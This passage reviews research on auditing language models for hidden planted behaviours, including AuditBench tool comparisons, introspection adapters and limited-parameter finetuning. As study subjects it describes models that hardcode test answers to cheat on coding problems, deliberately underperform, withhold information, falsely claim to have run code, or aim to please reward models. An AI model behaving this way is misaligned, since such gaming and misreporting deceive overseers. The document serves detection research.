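| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The SAE tool is a direct test of machine-written labels. It listed the labels of the 50 most active features at each token of 50 prompts, after Haiku had removed labels about syntax and dropped tokens whose labels had no common theme. SAEs provided little benefit on any of the four kinds of model, but they helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in eight of 16 attempts on that model with SAE labels and one of 16 without them. The labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent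 did better on the same model with other tools, succeeding 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with batch prefilling.

The researchers also tested the tools without the agent. They told a judge what the hidden behaviour was and asked whether each piece of a tool's output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on this test did not always help the agent. For example, one model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing programs that returned the expected test answers. One of its active features was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Any model that can program might have such a feature, though the label looks like a clue to someone who already knows about the cheating.

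Agents also used some tools badly. In two thirds of the attempts where text completion was available without batches, they never tried it. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to misbehaviours they didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating the false confessions.

The scoring doesn't penalise wrong guesses, although a person would have to check them in a real audit. If each successful attempt contained one matching guess, only about one guess in 17 would be right even with the best tool. An agent that always guessed the same ten of the 14 behaviours would score 71% without investigating anything. Haiku didn't have the list, but it may still have scored higher by guessing the kinds of behaviour researchers tend to plant.

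Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Batch text completion succeeded 82.6% to 86.6% of the time on models trained on documents, probably because those models can continue the kind of document that describes their behaviour. Its average across all models was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

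### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, avoid the reading of candidates by training a model to describe its own learned behaviour. For their main test, they made about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours, such as introducing errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter *A* to work with all of these versions. If version *i* differs from the original model *M* by the weights $\Delta_i$, and *y* is a true description of its behaviour in answer to question *x*, training minimises

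$$L(A) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{M+\Delta_i+A}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Every version of the model uses the same adapter, so the adapter can't succeed by memorising one description. It has to make each version describe whatever that version has learned. A second stage of training favours accurate descriptions over invented ones.

AuditBench's agent succeeded 59% of the time with this adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best tool, but the best tool in AuditBench's own results scored 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be very small. More impressively, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

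The standard for a correct description was loose. The judge was instructed to accept "mentions animal welfare on every subject" as a match for a model that withholds information from users who might harm animals. An auditor with that description would know which subject to investigate but be wrong about what the model does.

The adapter also made the Llama copy of Anthropic's 2025 model disclose 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with two without the adapter. But none of the model's answers mentioned the goal of pleasing reward models. Someone would have had to infer that goal from the list of habits, which is the same problem reviewers face with a list of features.

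False reports are common. When a model has none of the behaviours in the adapter's training examples, the adapter still tends to make it claim one. One test applied an adapter trained partly on deliberately underperforming models to two other such models. These two claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models without the behaviour. A single claim therefore only about doubles the odds that a model deliberately underperforms, for example raising a 1% probability to about 2%.

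Results also depend on the training examples. When the researchers included models with harmless personas in the training set, the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that this biased the adapter towards describing harmless behaviour.

The adapter works less well on behaviours the original model already had, which is a more serious problem for real audits. For two AuditBench behaviours, 22% and 26% of descriptions were correct when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training, but 8% and 10% were correct when it was there from the start. A developer could train an adapter on an early version of a model and use it to check later ones, but problems in the early version would be harder to find.

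### Testing for a named behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for a behaviour that someone has already named. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of it, but let training change only a random share *p* of the trainable weights. If $e_p$ measures how strongly the model then shows the behaviour on new prompts, and $e_1$ is the same measure after training all of those weights, the score is

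$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need less training to show it everywhere, and so get a higher score. The auditor doesn't need to know the context.

This method has also worked on behaviours that nobody planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adapter's weights, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Qwen's safety training may simply make anger and drug advice harder to elicit. Comparisons between models are better evidence, and the method did distinguish seven AuditBench models from an unmodified one. But the researchers chose those seven partly because those models showed their behaviours clearly.

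The best share of weights to train also varied between behaviours, and the researchers haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method could still help a reviewer who suspects a behaviour after reading a candidate's label, because writing examples of the behaviour may be easier than finding what triggers it.

### What carries over to natural behaviours

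A planted behaviour is known to exist, can be described in one sentence and often appears frequently in the right setting. A natural behaviour may have none of these properties. Frequent behaviours largely avoid the sampling problem, and a judge can easily compare a guess with a one-sentence description. A gradual change in how a model balances kindness against honesty would be harder to plant and score. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove Llama's existing quirks when they built AuditBench, so an agent could find a natural behaviour and get no credit for it.

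The same behaviour can be easy or hard to find, depending on how researchers plant it. Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to show three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Detection with activation oracles, steering and two other tools still varied greatly between training methods. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

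Planted habits were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed the examples into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to detect when a fresh model learned them by imitating another model. Natural behaviours also arise during ordinary training, so tests with habits added afterwards may well overstate the tools' ability to detect natural behaviours.

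Failures on planted behaviours probably carry over better than successes, because a method that misses a frequent behaviour is unlikely to find a rare one. But planting can also damage a model and make tools fail. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models with hidden decision rules and found that their chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. The researchers then planted the same rules with a less damaging training method. The logit lens, which converts activations directly into likely words, improved most at revealing the rules in the models whose general abilities had improved most. This is only a correlation, but some failures on planted behaviours may reflect a damaged model instead of a poor tool.

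*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on natural behaviours rather than planted ones. A language model read 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, many from real users, and flagged unexpected behaviour. It then edited the prompts to find the cause, at about $1 to $2 per investigation. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. With the function's inputs renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

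The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. It always saw the transcript, and in some tests it could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder up to five times. With the SAE, it could read up to 2,400 feature labels per prediction. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. Their output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. Claude needed to know whether one caused the other, and the natural language descriptions included an explicit statement of the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

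The task was different too, so this result doesn't prove that planted behaviours are misleading. An auditing agent has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas Claude already knew the behaviour and had to predict its cause. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were also simpler than those that concern auditors, and that more sophisticated ones may be easier to recognise in a model's activations. Giving Claude the same prediction task on AuditBench models would help show whether the tools failed because the behaviours were natural or because the task was different.
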